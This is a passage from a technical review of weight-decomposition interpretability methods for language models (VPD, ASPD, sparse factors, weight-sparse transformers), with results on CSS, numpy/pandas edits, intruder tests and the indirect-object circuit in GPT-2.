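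Training on those inputs alone would leave the pieces unconstrained in directions that the inputs never reach, so removing one could have unpredictable effects on other inputs. The earlier decomposition of GPT-2 on two sentences about sport ran this risk. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore train on ordinary text as well. The adversary can switch off the remainder Δ on the chosen text, so the pieces have to produce the output without it, but Δ stays fully on for ordinary text. The penalty for using pieces applies to both kinds of text, which pushes anything not needed for the chosen text into Δ.

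After checks on toy models and two short prompts, they applied this to CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, in the same four-layer model. The decomposition used about 7% as much computation as the full decomposition and produced 1,638 pieces. A model made of only these pieces behaved roughly like the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, and failed on every other language tested. Some pieces were surprisingly specific, such as one that responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python.

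The more demanding test used a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside the embedding. The model had memorised two lines that programmers often write, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The decomposition produced 248 pieces, some of which mattered for only one of the two lines. Removing the pieces specific to one line stopped the model from predicting that line's ending and left its predictions on other text almost unchanged.

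Vigouroux and Sharkey then swapped the write directions of a numpy piece and a pandas piece, rescaling them and leaving the read directions unchanged. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in ordinary code. It still predicted "np" and "pd" normally in unrelated contexts. They tried only two pairs of pieces, chosen in advance, and both swaps worked. This is some of the best evidence that the outer-product form matches something real in a model, because the training did not reward making pieces swappable. But memorised lines of code are an easy case, and knowledge about the world may be harder to edit.

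A targeted decomposition can also merge pieces that the full decomposition keeps separate. If two mechanisms are always active together on the chosen text, one piece can represent both. On the numpy and pandas lines, the targeted method found 77 pieces in the four-layer model, while the full decomposition used 1,708 on the same inputs.

Both targeted and full decompositions can miss backup mechanisms. When either of two circuits is enough to produce an answer, the penalty for using pieces favours keeping one and treating the other as unneeded. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small model with two attention layers, each able to copy a number without the other, and the decomposition missed many of the redundant pieces. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition, but not for numpy and pandas. Someone trying to erase dangerous knowledge could therefore remove every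 piece the method found and still leave a working copy in the model.

The full decomposition isn't completely reproducible either. According to Vigouroux and Sharkey, when two runs on the four-layer model started from different random values, the best-matching pieces had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 between their write directions and 0.51 between their read directions. This is far above chance, but another run would often find noticeably different directions. Some of the difference is harmless, because the directions within a mechanism of rank above one are arbitrary. Incomplete training and small shifts in the directions that connect two matrices may account for the rest.

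### Tying each piece to a feature

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that a matrix's weights leave too much freedom and that the model's activations should help to choose the pieces. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), was published in September 2026. It learns a list of features for the residual stream, as a sparse autoencoder does, together with one rank-one piece for each feature. At each token, the piece is on if its feature is active and off otherwise. The pieces approximate the matrix's output as

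ŷ = Σ_c g_c (v_c · x) u_c

where g_c is 1 or 0. Training requires the features to reproduce the residual stream and the active pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output. VPD learns mainly from the model's final output, which may be dozens of layers away.

Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models and ran an intruder test on 200 pieces per method. Each test used five texts, so guessing would score 0.2. They also included a transcoder for the same matrix, treating the transcoder as a set of rank-one pieces with thresholds.

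| Method | GPT-2 small, first MLP input matrix | Gemma-2-2B, a middle MLP output matrix | Qwen-3-8B, a middle attention output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, ignoring importances below 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

On the two larger models, VPD's pieces were hardly more coherent than chance. Many also responded to the same tokens. In Gemma, the average overlap between two pieces was 0.44 for VPD and 0.03 for ASPD.

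The results don't show that VPD fails on large models in general. Cao and colleagues tested one matrix from each model, each of a different type, so we can't separate the effect of model size from that of matrix type. They trained VPD themselves with the same loss weights for all three models, although Braun and colleagues' paper comes with a detailed guide to tuning it. VPD's developers had also decomposed all of a model's matrices together. A single matrix in the middle of a large model may affect the final output too little for VPD to learn much from it.

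Still, two findings suggest that poor tuning doesn't fully explain the difficulty. Cao and colleagues gave VPD the same local training signal as ASPD, and its score on Qwen rose only to 0.24, or 0.34 with the cutoff at 0.1. Yan and colleagues also trained VPD on single matrices, in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models, and its standard form didn't reproduce the original models well enough for their comparison of circuits.

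A deeper problem is that the two methods have different requirements for a piece. ASPD's pieces don't have to add up to the weights or be removable in any combination. VPD's rules exclude the specialised pieces described in the last section, one for each direction in which inputs occur. ASPD allows them, so it could return a readable piece for every feature even where the matrix performs one general operation. The labels would then describe the features passing through the matrix, not how the weights are organised.

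Cao and colleagues tested both requirements by adding them to the transcoder. Requiring the pieces to add up to the weights lowered its score on Qwen from 0.60 to 0.36, and requiring them to be removable lowered it to 0.22. Dropping either requirement from VPD with the local signal raised its score only slightly, to between 0.27 and 0.28. The requirements therefore seem to make the pieces much less readable, at least in these versions, but they don't explain all of VPD's poor results. Cao and colleagues still think the removal requirement has value and leave it for later work.

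Their editing test is harder to pass with good labels alone. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each matrix's output and picked one of its features as a target. They then subtracted from the weights the pieces with the largest estimated effect on that feature, and measured the target's share of the total change in features. In Qwen, this share was 6.7 times as high for ASPD's chosen pieces as for random ones, compared with 0.9 times for VPD. ASPD's ratio was 2.7 in Gemma and 3.1 in GPT-2, and it reached 11.1 in Qwen when they targeted several features at once.

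Those ratios don't show how imprecise the edits were. For the single-feature edits in Qwen, only about 5% of the total change fell on the target. One likely reason is that ASPD uses a piece only when its feature is active, while subtracting the piece from the weights affects every token. Nothing in the training limits the piece's effect on tokens where the feature is inactive.

### The indirect-object circuit again

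Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces and looked for the circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They used the known map of attention heads as a guide and tried to identify which pieces are responsible for what each head does.

An output piece in duplicate-token head 3.0 responds to repeated names. In an induction head, a query piece for names works with a key piece for tokens that follow a name, and removing the pair from the weights eliminated the head's induction pattern. The outputs of these two heads feed pieces of inhibition head 8.6 that respond to names, and more strongly to repeated ones. In head 8.6, a query piece for prepositions and a key piece for repeated names direct attention from "to" to the second "John", and removing this pair suppressed that attention. Output pieces in head 8.6 then influence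 the queries of the mover heads.

This agrees well with the earlier account and adds labels for steps inside the heads. The decomposition used no information about the task, so finding pieces that fit it is encouraging. But the researchers knew which heads and positions to examine, and studied a single sentence. In mover head 9.6, they found a piece for female words that promotes female names and suppresses male ones, but no piece specific to "Mary". The piece for female words is enough to choose between Mary and John, but it couldn't explain how a model chooses between Mary and Anna. The labels also contain little about position, which Merullo and colleagues had found that the dominant inhibition directions encode.

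### Sparse connections instead of few pieces

All these methods try to use few pieces at a time, but each piece is a pair of vectors that uses nearly every input coordinate and affects nearly every output coordinate. With the sparse factors of Yan and colleagues, each piece is still an outer product, but it uses only a few input coordinates and affects only a few output coordinates.

They fit the factors to a small sample of the matrix's real inputs, using less than 1% as much data as the methods they compare against. For replacements of equal quality, their circuits generally needed fewer units and connections than those built from transcoders or a modified VPD. They tested this on models up to Qwen3.5-27B, far larger than any model VPD's developers have decomposed. Factorisations with dense vectors didn't give the same advantage, so it comes from the sparsity and not from the two-factor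 form.

Counting connections favours sparse vectors, since a dense rank-one piece has thousands of connections by construction. A short list of coordinates also has a less clear meaning in the residual stream, which has no natural axes. Sparsity is easier to justify on the side of a matrix that connects to MLP neurons.

Another approach is to train a model with sparse weights from the start, which encourages it to use the coordinates. In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained a Python code model in which about 99% of the weights are zero. Each nonzero weight is the simplest kind of outer product, since it reads one coordinate and writes to one other. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined how many of these weights a person could describe.

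The researchers set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed a rule, written as a short program, to identify those places. To test it, the researchers switched the weight back on only where the rule applied. A good rule had to recover at least three quarters of the lost performance and apply to at most half of all tokens. Switching the weight on only where the rule did not apply could recover no more than a quarter.

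| Model | Same text used to write the rule | Ten new samples of text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of children's stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The figures give the share of sampled non-zero MLP weights that have a good rule. The right-hand column counts a weight only if its average score on new text is reliably high. For Pythia, 12% of the weights seemed to have a good rule at first, but almost none did on new text. Studies that label pieces and judge the labels on the same examples could easily overestimate how many pieces they explain.

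Sparse training makes individual weights much easier to describe, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short description of this kind. Yan and colleagues cite an estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Training a new sparse model also doesn't explain the dense ones already in use.
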